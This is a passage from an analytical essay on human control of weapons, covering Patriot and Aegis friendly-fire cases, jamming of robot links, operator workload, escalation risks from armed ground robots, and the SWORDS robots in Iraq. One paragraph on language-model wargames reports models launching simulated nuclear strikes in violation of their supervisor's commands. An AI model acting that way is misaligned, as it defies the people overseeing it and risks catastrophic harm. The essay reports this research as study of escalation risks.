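Hawley concludes more bluntly that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He reports that officials regularly considered the requirement for human control met with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. The Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had taught them.

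The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the whole campaign and judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas, and none did any damage. The board blamed the friendly-fire incidents on three problems. Identification friend or foe (IFF) had already performed badly in exercises, air-defence systems shared information poorly, and Patriot operated largely automatically. That way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few missiles while the coalition flew 41,000 sorties. The board recommended more operator oversight and control.

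Those figures show that even a tiny error rate can produce a large share of wrong targets when nearly everything in view is harmless. Patriot shot at two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, an error rate of about one in 20,000. But it shot at only nine real missiles, so two of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were mistakes. The same arithmetic applies to a border where hundreds of farmers pass for every infiltrator.

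After a Patriot unit shot down an F/A-18, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. They now needed Air Force approval for each shot, which would often take longer than a ballistic missile's flight. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that it was lucky no more missiles came.

By about 2020, according to Brookings, the Army's manual allowed Patriot crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, while they typically engaged ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. This rule protects an aircraft only if the system identifies it correctly, and Patriot had earlier labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and shot at the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. A ground robot that needed approval to shoot people but not to shoot drones would have the same weakness.

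### Aegis and the value of four minutes

The US Navy's ship-based Aegis system does much the same job as Patriot. According to CSET's comparison, it offers nearly the same range of modes, including a human-on-the-loop one, but the Navy uses it differently. Several sailors help identify a radar track, and they can do so by hand even in an automatic mode. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, while Navy training stressed that the equipment could fail and that the sailors were responsible.

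In a 1991 training manual, the Navy told crews that a missing IFF reply might only mean faulty equipment, and that they should get as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, they had to assume the contact was an enemy. Under time pressure, Navy crews would therefore have drawn the same conclusion from a missing reply as the Patriot crew did.

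In 1988 the crew of the Vincennes had about four minutes between the Iranian airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. They shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. *Machine Failing* (2024), a journal article on software in military accidents, reports that Aegis had correct data showing the airliner climbing, but its display had no indicator of whether altitude was rising or falling. An engineer with combat experience had argued for one in the 1970s but lost the argument. Sailors had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch pads, while their ship was fighting Iranian boats. This account makes the West Point researchers' suggestion that the crew simply rejected a correct machine less convincing.

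A reused track number may also have misled the crew. According to one reconstruction, the system gave the airliner a new number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. A sailor who asked about the old number would have learned that the Navy aircraft was descending, and could have mistaken it for the airliner.

| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Iranian airliner, 1988 |
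|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon system | Patriot | Patriot | Aegis |
| What the crew thought it was | An anti-radiation missile | A ballistic missile | A fighter |
| What misled them | A wrong label and no IFF reply | A false radar track | Correct data on a poor display |
| Time available | About 1 minute | Very little, for a supposed ballistic missile | About 4 minutes |
| Deaths | 2 | 1 | 290 |

Three accidents are far too few to compare error rates, and an airliner carries more people than a fighter, so the death tolls don't show that the Army's approach is safer. Kahn and colleagues rightly conclude only that neither approach is fail-safe. The Vincennes case shows that four minutes and several people aren't enough if the display makes the important fact hard to see.

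*Machine Failing* traces the errors in both systems to development contracts that left little room for operators' complaints until the design was nearly finished. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in the field. This is slightly overstated, since commanders changed Patriot's procedures within days. But they had to add their second look to an automatic mode that gave operators few chances to intervene, and the second look failed immediately.

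### From missiles to machine guns

Human control is mostly easier with a ground robot than with Patriot. People on foot are slow, which gives the operator more time to decide. The operator can also shout a challenge, fire a warning shot or stop after one short burst, whereas a Patriot crew can only choose whether to launch and then perhaps abort.

The biggest difference is who is in danger. The Patriot crew believed that a missile was about to hit them. A robot's operator, like those who held back the wagons in 2025, risks only a machine by waiting. Brookings reports that Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses recommends accepting more risk to the machine to wait or move closer for a better look. In the Tornado case, waiting would probably have revealed the mistake. The argument for waiting is much weaker when a robot guards a trench with soldiers in it.

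Identifying targets is also harder on the ground than in the air. Radar shows an aircraft's speed, height and course, and many friendly aircraft carry a device that answers an identification signal. Civilians on the ground carry no such device, and a person crawling through a hedge at night is harder to interpret than a flight path. A man can also stop being a legitimate target in a second by dropping his rifle, and a bullet already fired can't be called back.

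A gun such as Bullfrog faces a situation much closer to Patriot's when it is used against small drones, especially if friendly and enemy drones share the sky. The lessons of 2003 apply to that use with little change.

### When the link fails

In the runner example the operator had 2 seconds to spare, so an attacker could make the decision late by jamming the link for only 3 seconds at the right moment. If an in-the-loop gun holds fire by default, the attacker then gets past it. The same 3 seconds of jamming would stop a veto from reaching an on-the-loop gun, which would fire at whoever was running.

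Armies have long known about this weakness. In *Robots Arming for Combat Duty*, written when the US Army hoped to have an armed robot as early as 2013, Seffers reported that jamming could make soldiers lose control of one. Soldiers who tested such robots also found that they could sneak up from behind and throw a blanket over the cameras, which blinds the operator even though the radio link still works.

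Ukrainian units, as mentioned earlier, fit robots with several control systems so that an operator can switch among radio, satellite and cable. These fail for different reasons:

- *Radio* is cheap and light, but hills block it and a nearby jammer can drown it out.
- *Satellite* links pass over hills and reach much further. The antenna needs a clear view of the sky, and the army depends on whoever runs the satellites. A signal by way of a satellite in geostationary orbit, some 36,000 kilometres up, also takes about half a second to go out and come back, while low satellites add very little.
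- *Fibre-optic cable* gives a radio jammer nothing to jam. It suits a fixed tower like those on the Gaza fence. Behind a moving vehicle it can snag, or a shell or another vehicle can cut it, and the robot can go no further than the length of the reel.

Single links presumably fail often, since units pay for several on a machine that usually lasts about a day. Spare links are better at saving the robot than at keeping an operator in control of a particular decision. If the operator needs 5 seconds to notice that the radio has failed and switch to satellite, the robot may survive the outage, but the runner will have arrived before the operator can respond.

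An operator can also have a reliable link to a weapon but poor links to everyone else. The battery that shot down the Tornado was still waiting for its communications equipment from the United States, and could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring unit's radio. It therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace, and its poor communications may also have kept it from getting the codes for a second type of IFF. The British inquiry thought a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

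Some ground robots have safeguards against the equivalent mistake. Seffers describes MAARS, an American tracked robot that could carry a machine gun. Its controller displayed a map of friendly forces' positions, and a lockout prevented the robot from firing towards its own operator unless somebody overrode the lockout. If the data link behind such a map fails, the map may still show a squad where it was ten minutes ago. An operator with that outdated map might be more confident of the squad's position than one with no map.

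### Does jamming lead to guns that fire by themselves?

If a gun holds fire when it loses its radio link, an enemy can cheaply disarm it by jamming the link. An army that loses positions this way will probably ask for guns that need no link, and makers will have an incentive to supply them.

For ground robots in Ukraine, the public evidence so far shows automation of driving much more than of shooting. In the cases described earlier, software reportedly did some of the driving, but people fired the weapons. The Sky Sentinel turret reportedly shot down a target without human input, but it is an anti-aircraft weapon, and the speed of its targets explains its automation at least as well as jamming does.

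It makes sense to automate driving before firing, because bad driving usually loses only the robot, while bad shooting may kill nearby friendly soldiers. But self-driving also adds to the pressure on the firing decision, because it lets armed robots travel beyond radio range.

A designer could relax the hold-fire default gradually, justifying each step by the loss of the radio link. One version might let an operator pick a bunker on the video and have the robot finish the last 200 metres through jamming, which is still human-in-the-loop control. The next might accept "any vehicle on this road" as the target, and the operator would then no longer be in the loop.

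### Long nights and too many robots

Hawley's work on the 2003 shootdowns began with an email from a general, who asked how to produce vigilance at the right moment in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer is that people are very poor at watching a system that nearly always works, and he considers it unrealistic to expect them to stay alert for long periods when nothing unusual happens. When something does go wrong, they notice it later and take longer to understand it than if they had been running the system by hand.

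Boredom therefore leaves less time to decide. If a tired operator takes 8 seconds instead of 5 to notice the runner's alarm, the delay uses up the 2 spare seconds and makes the decision a second late, even without jamming or another target.

More automation doesn't reduce the need for training. The operator has less to do but needs to understand the system well enough to recognise an unusual failure. After 1991 the US Army nevertheless gave Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Hawley reports that the Army later added lessons on incidents like those of 2003, but that crews still made the same kind of mistake when tests didn't follow the script.

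An operator can also have too much to do, especially if one person controls several robots. Researchers call the number of robots that one person can handle *fan-out*. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work usefully by itself, and on interaction time, which is how long the operator then has to spend on it. Each robot needs one interaction in every cycle of neglect time plus interaction time, so the number of robots that fit into the cycle is

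fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot drives by itself for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help, one operator can handle 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4 robots. In rubble or under fire, the robot might drive by itself for only 10 seconds and then need 30 seconds of help, which reduces the number to 10 ÷ 30 + 1, or about 1.3, so in practice one robot per operator. The reported assault by 28 robots near Lyman would have needed seven operators at the better ratio and 28 at the worse one.

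The formula gives an upper limit because it leaves out the time an operator needs to remember where each robot is and what it was doing. If that takes 5 seconds per switch, the interaction time in the easier case rises to 25 seconds and the fan-out falls from 4 to 3.4, so the operator can handle three robots instead of four. The formula also assumes that robots need help one at a time, but robots in the same attack tend to need it together because the same ambush or jammer affects all of them.

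Guns raise a more serious problem, because at the full fan-out of four the operator is busy every second. Suppose one of the four robots raises an alarm at a random moment, and the operator finishes with the current robot before turning to it. Three-quarters of the time the operator is busy with a different robot, and in nine-tenths of those cases more than 2 seconds of the 20-second interaction remain. The operator is therefore too late for the runner in about 68 per cent of alarms. With two robots the figure is about 23 per cent. Fan-out measures how many robots a person can keep moving, but the same person can properly supervise far fewer guns.

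The Fort Knox trial kept this load low by having one vehicle advance while the other three waited. It didn't show what one operator would do if all four sent images of possible targets at once.

Better self-driving raises neglect time, and software can also take over when an operator is struggling. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) tested an unarmed robot that either the operator or the software could switch between manual and automatic driving, using tasks modelled on disaster response. In simulation, operators navigated better, did better at a separate mental task and had a lower workload than when only they could switch. With a real robot, however, the operator and the software sometimes competed for control. On an armed robot, the software could drive the vehicle off while the operator is trying to hold the sight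 on somebody and decide whether he is surrendering.

An army could give the gun its own operator, who doesn't drive, works short shifts and watches only one or two weapons. South Korea's SGR-A1 reportedly needed at least two people for each robot. This would help with both boredom and overload, but it requires more soldiers per robot, and armies mostly buy these machines because they are short of soldiers.

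## Does a human decision to fire prevent unintended escalation?

A robot can worsen a crisis without firing, even if an army solves the problems of time, attention and jamming. Suppose each robot has its own rested operator with a clear view of the situation and a secure link, and the gun never fires without that operator's command. The command still does not affect where the robot stands, where its software drives it, or what its owner does after losing it.

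### One robot on a disputed border

In a hypothetical case, two neighbouring countries are at peace but disagree about a stretch of border. One has a tracked robot armed with a machine gun under human-in-the-loop control. A brigade commander posts it on a bare ridge 100 metres from the border. He has left the ridge empty for years because a squad there would be too exposed. Across the valley, the neighbour's soldiers see a machine gun pointing at their supply road, and their commander moves an anti-tank team forward.

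That night somebody jams satellite navigation in the area. The robot's driving software steers it around a washed-out track and 150 metres into the neighbour's territory. Any crisis that results is accidental escalation, because no commander intended the crossing. If the brigade commander had sent the robot there believing the ground was his own side's, the escalation would be inadvertent.

A patrol of four soldiers finds the robot. The operator's map still shows the robot on its own side of the border, so he plays a recorded order to halt. The soldiers hear a foreign machine giving them orders in their own country, and they raise their rifles. The operator could fire, but he waits and calls his captain. The patrol then shoots out the robot's camera and one of its tracks, and tows it away in the morning.

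By noon the owner's general staff is considering whether to protest, demand the robot back, shell the wreck to keep its software secret, or send soldiers to recover it.

| Stage | Who decides | How the crisis can grow | Can firing authorisation stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting | Brigade commander | The neighbour sees a threat to its road and moves weapons forward | No |
| Straying | Driving software | An armed machine crosses the border | No |
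| Challenge | Operator | The robot kills a soldier in his own country | Yes, if the operator withholds it |
| Shots at the robot | Patrol, then operator | The two sides exchange fire | It can stop the robot's return fire but not the patrol's shots |
| Response | General staff and government | Shelling or a raid kills people | No |

Firing authorisation can prevent the worst single event in this scenario, the death of a soldier on his own soil. But it applies at only two of the five stages, and its effect there depends on the operator's orders. If the rules let an operator defend the robot as a soldier would defend himself, he may shoot back and kill someone without breaking the rules.

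The patrol also can't see that a cautious person controls the gun, so the soldiers must guess whether it will shoot them, and they may shoot first. The operator's restraint would do more to prevent escalation if the neighbour knew about it.

### What the operator's distance changes

If a squad were in the robot's place, four lost soldiers would meet four armed strangers in the dark, and any of the eight might fire because waiting could get him killed. The robot's operator has no such reason to hurry. He can take a minute to think, and an officer can watch the same video and take over the decision.

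Senior control over the decision to fire matters because soldiers on the spot sometimes cause the escalation their leaders want to avoid. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without Moscow's authorisation. According to Lin-Greenberg (2022) in *Wargame of Drones*, a study of how the loss of uncrewed aircraft affects crises, this nearly triggered American strikes on the island's air defences. With a remote weapon, headquarters could reserve the authority to fire, but this would slow decisions and increase dependence on the communications link.

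A person can also recognise behaviour that nobody programmed the software to look for, as the Ukrainian operators did when they read a cardboard sign and held back their explosive wagons. At the border, one of the soldiers might lower his rifle and point at a map. Yuna Wong and her colleagues at RAND, in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), expect machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. But an operator who has a narrow view, and who may not hear or understand the soldiers' shouts, will also miss some signals. His calm also depends on having no friendly soldiers behind the robot who would die if he waited too long.

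The remaining argument for restraint is that states react less forcefully to losing an uncrewed machine than to losing people. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million. President Trump remarked that a person on board would have made a big difference, and the United States replied with a cyberattack. Lin-Greenberg contrasts the muted responses to the drone losses with the large American mobilisation in 1969, after North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane and killed 31 people.

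These cases are suggestive, but they differ in more than whether there was a crew. A fighter jet, for instance, is worth much more than a small drone. Governments can also hold back after losing people, as President Nixon did in 1969 when he ordered no strike despite the 31 deaths.

### Seven teams and a lost aircraft

Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to isolate the effect of the crew by running the same simulated crisis seven times. He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to teams of three to five. Each team played an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to draft a response for a senior commander.

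In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring US ally, and the wreckage falls inside Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a small plane and that its crew of four had died.

All three teams whose aircrew had been killed proposed military strikes, and none of the four drone teams did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to propose strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly those three is 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent. Lin-Greenberg claims no statistical result from so few games and relies more on what the players said to each other.

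Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." Those who had lost a crew spoke more angrily. But both groups mostly discussed practical matters, such as how to prevent the next attack without provoking a bigger one. The drone teams worried more than Lin-Greenberg had expected that doing nothing would make the United States look weak.

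The drone teams' restraint had limits, and three of the four responded in ways that could make the next incident more dangerous. One threatened to use force next time and planned to send fighter jets to escort future drones, which would have put pilots where there had been none. Another raised the alert level and flew another reconnaissance mission, and a third staged a show of force near the contested region. The fourth team moved its flights further from the border.

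Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 American military officers in a survey. They chose among five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it had a pilot, even if the pilot survived. This comparison is useful because the crewed aircraft in the games always came with four deaths, which made it impossible to separate the effect of a crew from the effect of the deaths.

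The experiments had other limits. All the players were American, none of them was an elected politician, and they responded to a script instead of an opponent who could retaliate. A wargame can show that a response is plausible but can't predict what a government will do.

The results probably apply to the owner of the robot on the ridge. If anything, the owner has less cause to retaliate than the players did, because its machine was in the wrong country, unlike theirs. But the results concern the side that loses a machine. The Predator was unarmed, whereas a robot with a machine gun can kill the other side's soldiers. If the operator had shot one of the patrol, the neighbour would have been in the position of the teams that proposed strikes.

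### Safer incidents, but more of them

An army that replaces squads with robots may get milder incidents and still end up with more escalation, because it may also get more incidents. The expected number of serious escalations in a year is

number of incidents × chance that one incident escalates

Suppose squads on a border get into 4 incidents a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of escalating seriously. The army can then expect one serious escalation every five years. If robots cut the chance to 1 per cent, serious escalations become less frequent only when there are fewer than 20 incidents a year. At 40 incidents a year, the army can expect a serious escalation every two and a half years, twice as often as with squads.

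All these numbers are invented, and none of the wargames provides real estimates for ground robots. Still, there are good reasons to expect more incidents. The brigade commander put a robot on a ridge where he would not have put a squad. Lin-Greenberg told Space Daily that states are more willing to use uncrewed systems in disputes and less likely to retaliate when they lose one. Opponents can learn to exploit this restraint. In another wargame he reports, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone when they didn't expect retaliation. The patrol at the border might have hesitated much longer before firing on four soldiers.

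The chance of escalation may also start low and then rise. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to bring harsher responses, especially from states with few drones. An army that loses three of its six armed robots in a month may feel it has to act, while the same loss would matter little to Ukraine, which uses thousands of ground robots.

The visibility of the machines also matters. According to *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, from the American research centre CNA, some uncrewed systems avoid a response because the other side doesn't detect them or can't tell who sent them. They may provoke a response more readily when used openly, and a gun on a bare ridge is in plain view.

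Some of the extra incidents may replace worse ones. In his later book, Lin-Greenberg writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", meaning that states can express hostility by destroying each other's machines where they might once have killed people. This is a benefit if both governments understand such an attack the same way.

### RAND's wargame

The two sides in RAND's 2020 wargame understood such attacks differently. The game was set in a future in which China dominates East Asia, while the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it. Both sides had many autonomous weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research institute, published an account of the moves.

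In one wargame, China announced that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the AI system that advised it. Japan and the United States then held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences set to fire without human approval. China only watched the exercises, then followed its AI's advice and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players couldn't see the point of the blockade, and it failed.

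China then took a harder line, using submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port and sinking an uncrewed cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot them down. The allies decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first human deaths in the game. China replied with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleet, which withdrew after suffering damage and casualties.

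In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), an interview about the project, Wong recalled that the designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. She said the first deaths "really raised the temperature" and the game was different afterwards.

Japan and the United States mostly let people decide and put machines at the front. RAND considers this the less escalatory mix, because people can stop to think and losing a machine is less serious than losing a person. China let machines make many of its decisions but still had people at the front, such as the submarine's crew. RAND considers that mix the most dangerous, because events can move too fast for people to control and every loss kills people. But the allies' mix left them reacting to China, which largely determined when the conflict escalated.

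This supports human control over firing, but less strongly than it first appears. The side that relied on human decisions killed first. China had apparently regarded uncrewed ships and aircraft as low-risk targets, but the allied players, after some delay, disagreed and deliberately sank the submarine. From China's side, this was inadvertent escalation, because it had crossed a line without knowing it mattered. Requiring a person to approve every shot would not have prevented it, since the allied players approved theirs.

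The game also complicates Lin-Greenberg's results, since the allies responded to the loss of uncrewed machines by killing people. They probably did so because they had lost several machines during a blockade, while the teams in his study had lost one. That fits his warning about repeated losses.

RAND lists the speed of autonomous systems as a cause of inadvertent escalation in the game. But in the published sequence of moves, misreading seems to have done at least as much harm as speed. The Americans had plenty of time to think about the lone destroyer and still didn't know what it meant. If a human had commanded it, they could at least have asked what a person in that position would want.

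To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had, as the allies did with their missile defences. A government on our imagined border could try the same by announcing that its guns now fire without human approval. The neighbour might take that as a warning or as preparation for an attack, and it would have no way to check either the announcement or a later promise that the government had restored human control.

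RAND's game was exploratory. Neither China nor the United States had such weapons at the front in large numbers in 2020, so the machines' behaviour presumably reflected what the participants imagined. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, gives some reason for caution. In its randomised crisis games in early 2023, varying how far a rival great power had adopted AI had no observable effect on the players' strategies. However, those games tested what players believed about a rival, not what happens when machines make some of the moves. RAND's game is best read as showing one way a crisis could escalate, not how likely that is.

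### Can a sentry robot prevent a war?

Velez-Green argued in 2015 that an autonomous weapon can raise the threshold for aggression in some situations, and gave South Korea's SGR-A1 as his example. He was responding to critics who feared that conflict would become more common if weapons reduced the risk to soldiers. His reasoning is roughly that a turret feels no fear under sniper fire, and that enough turrets could stop a mass attack that would overwhelm human sentries. If North Korean commanders expect an attack to fail, they have less reason to order one.

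The example suits the argument well because a fixed turret can't stray across a line, which removes one stage of the border incident. Both armies also know where the line runs, and according to Velez-Green there are no civilians in the zone.

But his argument is about deliberate attack. Deterrence doesn't prevent an army's own software from misidentifying a defector as an infiltrator. A gun that made a planned invasion less likely could also make an accidental clash more likely, and whether it prevents war depends on both effects.

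The argument also depends on the gun firing without human approval, a capability Samsung denied it had. If a person must approve every shot, the operator can't approve them fast enough to stop a large enough rush. Requiring approval therefore reduces mistaken shots but makes the gun a weaker deterrent against this kind of attack.

A further objection, suggested by RAND's game, is that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. Lin-Greenberg's results help explain why. An attacker can expect a violent response for killing ten sentries but may expect only a protest for wrecking ten turrets. Because people place a low value on a machine, its loss is less likely to start a war, but attackers are also more tempted to target it.

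A defender of Velez-Green could answer that soldiers at the border make a threat of revenge more effective, but that a country can also deter an attack by making it likely to fail. A good turret can do that even if people would not mourn its loss as they would a soldier's. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation completed in 2023, gives some support to both sides. It models two major powers confronting each other over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving an attacker's prospects, lowering the economic cost of fighting or raising its political benefits, though none of these effects is guaranteed. But the United States could also deter aggression by investing in technology that improved its own prospects of success and made it cheaper to mobilise.

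Velez-Green is probably right that a sentry robot can discourage some planned attacks in a place like Korea, when the enemy weighs its chances. It's much harder to say that one ever has, because prevented attacks are hard to observe and, if SIPRI is right, South Korea never fielded the SGR-A1 inside the Demilitarized Zone.

The question is becoming practical again. *South Korean Military-AI Integration* (Choi, 2026) reports that AI already does surveillance along the demilitarised zone and that a shrinking population is forcing South Korea to replace human sentries. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2026) warns that uncrewed and AI-based monitoring there could contribute to unintended conflict unless governments deliberately manage the risks, which it thinks they can do. It says the same of any future demilitarised zone between Russia and Ukraine.

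### When the human decision is the disaster

In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf at the time and had followed them into Iranian waters. Its captain believed the approaching aircraft was a fighter about to attack, and he authorised two missiles.

The ship's computer held the correct data, though it displayed them poorly, and the missiles did not launch until he gave permission. The disaster happened anyway, so requiring a human decision to fire is not enough to guarantee that one will be prevented.

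This case had the same early stages as the border incident. Before the airliner appeared, the ship was already in a fight and had crossed a boundary it should not have crossed, and both facts made the airliner look more like a threat. A rule about who may authorise a missile launch would not have prevented either.

The case supports the argument for restraint in one respect. The captain thought his crew was about to die. If he had been commanding an uncrewed ship from shore, he could have let the aircraft come within sight and risked only the ship.

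A person's approval can also make a mistake look deliberate. If a gun fires because of a broken wire, its owner can call the shot a malfunction and may be able to show the wire as evidence. If an officer identified the target and gave the order, the victims have better reason to believe that his government intended the attack. Many Iranians never accepted that the crew of the Vincennes had made an honest mistake. An army that says publicly that a human controls every shot will find it harder to convince others that a particular shot was unintended.

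The shootdown didn't lead to a wider war. About two weeks later, Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq, and it later took its case over the attack to the International Court of Justice. Iran had many reasons to want a ceasefire by then, so the episode is weak evidence that mistaken shots usually don't cause escalation. It does show that the side that was hit also has a decision to make, and that this decision may matter more than the decision to fire.

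The people who authorise shots will increasingly rely on AI, and its errors may look to them like confident advice. In the roundtable *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz discusses faults already seen in civilian systems, such as poor training data and data that an adversary has deliberately corrupted. In a conflict, these faults could cause deaths and escalation. An operator who approves a shot based on corrupted data has made a human decision in the same sense as the captain did.

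### Choosing a response with a language model

AI could also influence the last stage of the border incident, when the general staff picks a response. Researchers have tested this with language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute and placed them in a military crisis. They conclude that nobody yet knows where the escalation comes from. A model's instructions are one influence. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had a small model play eight countries over 14 simulated days, ten times for each set of instructions. Telling it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76. However, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms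 Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises a 2025 study of 12 models by Xu and colleagues, in which some models launched simulated nuclear strikes in violation of their supervisor's commands and better reasoning didn't reduce the danger. The models in these experiments played or advised leaders and didn't control robots, so the results bear on the general staff's choice and not on the operator's. They are also a poor guide to how people would behave, since wargames have traditionally been valuable because they record human judgement, as an essay in War on the Rocks points out.

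### Rules for where robots go

Firing authorisation can't prevent trouble at most stages of the incident, so an army needs other precautions at those stages. Breaking Defense (2024) reports on a tabletop game that CNAS ran with Stanford's Hoover Institution about encounters between American and Chinese uncrewed craft at sea and in the air. Existing traffic rules for ships and aircraft often don't fit uncrewed craft. The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for their own craft even if China refused to sign up to them or broke them after signing.

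Their reasoning also applies on land. The robot on the ridge was 100 metres from the line and ended up 150 metres beyond it, so its navigation was off by at least 250 metres. If the owner had kept its armed robots 500 metres back, the same error would have left this one on its own side, whatever the neighbour did. But the owner would have to give up the ridge, and the neighbour could then take it, so a government is more likely to accept such a rule where the ground has little military value.

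The owner could also have the robot stop when it loses its position, and have its gun switch to safe near the line until an officer rearms it. Both measures would make the robot easier to capture. A telephone line between the two local headquarters would cost almost nothing. As soon as the operator realised where the robot was, his captain could call to say that it had strayed, that its gun was on safe and that he would like it back. The neighbour might not believe him, but its patrol would at least have an explanation for the robot other than an attack.

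## Can a human in the loop stop a robot from going rogue?

The robot that strayed over the disputed border had already gone rogue in a small way, because it drove where nobody meant it to go. Only its operator could fire its weapon, and the operator's decision not to fire kept four soldiers alive. But this control over the weapon did not prevent the robot from driving across the border.

Makers and officials usually answer the fear of rogue robots by saying that a human controls the trigger. Before the US Army sent its first armed ground robots to Iraq, officials stressed that the robots would shoot only when an operator pressed a button after identifying a target on video, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*. Bob Quinn, whose company built the robots, said the only difference for the soldier was that his weapon was up to half a mile away instead of at his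 shoulder. Bullfrog's maker gives a similar assurance about its software protections.

The assurance covers the shot. How much it says about a robot going rogue depends on what has gone wrong:

| What goes wrong | When firing authorisation blocks the shot | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | The fault spares the firing circuit, and nobody is firing at that moment | The vehicle or the barrel moves by itself |
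| Misidentification | The operator notices the error | The operator makes the same error, or a different one |
| Hostile takeover | The attacker can't issue the command | The attacker drives the robot or falsifies its picture |
| The software's pursuit of a goal | The software can't reach the trigger, and the operator has independent evidence | The software chooses where to go, what to show and when to ask |

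### The robots that "turned" on their soldiers

The robot in Iraq was SWORDS, a small tracked Talon robot with a light machine gun on top. Foster-Miller, a Massachusetts company, had converted it from a bomb-disposal machine, and three went there in mid-2007. A soldier teleoperated the gun from a terminal.

The following spring, The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) made SWORDS famous by jokingly reporting that the robots had rebelled almost at once and that the Army had retired them from combat. The article was based on a remark that Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat systems, made at a robotics conference: "The gun started moving when it was not intended to move."

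Foster-Miller called the story an urban legend. Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe* relays the company's list of three uncommanded movements, all before the robot passed its safety certification. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint caused another. In the third, a motor burnt out and the robot slid backwards down a hill. The company addressed the wiring and soldering faults by soldering joints twice and adding redundant circuits. Fahey then wrote that SWORDS was still deployed and that the Army would "continue to expand the use of armed robots" (quoted in Engadget's *Armed robots not pulled from Iraq after all*).

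The correction was right that the robots had not rebelled, but it made them sound more successful than they were. Magnuson reported in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* that senior officers had put all three in fixed positions behind sandbags. They were still deployed, but they weren't doing the job the Army had bought them for. Quinn complained that if the robot couldn't move, the Army might as well put the gun on a tripod. Fahey had also told the conference that the gun never fired by itself, but that "everybody lost confidence in it". He blamed an urgent request from the field, which had left too little time for thorough engineering.

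It still isn't clear which part of the robot moved. Fahey spoke of the turret. About a decade after the deployment, Magnuson wrote in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* that the chassis had moved without a command at a demonstration for senior officers shortly before the robots left for Iraq. The accounts may describe different incidents from the maker's list.

None of them includes an unauthorised shot. This is mild evidence that requiring a human to pull the trigger works, but the test was easy. *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), a US Army officer's paper against arming such robots, quotes an official statement that the Army had used SWORDS for surveillance and guard duty and had not yet used its gun in combat. The three armed robots sat behind sandbags, so their record can't show how the firing circuit would behave after a month of driving over rubble under fire.

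A turret that turns without a command is dangerous even if it doesn't fire, because friendly soldiers are usually close by. Shay writes that concrete, stone and steel weaken the radio signals these robots used, so in a town the operator had to stay within a few dozen yards.

Fahey warned that one really bad accident could keep armed robots out of the field for 10 to 20 years. The Army lost interest without such an accident. It had a requirement for 80 more SWORDS but never fielded them, and Defense News reported in 2019 that the service had resisted arming ground vehicles for years. Money and unsettled tactics also played a part, but Magnuson treats SWORDS as an early case of a technology abandoned because of mistrust.

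### Nine deaths at Lohatla

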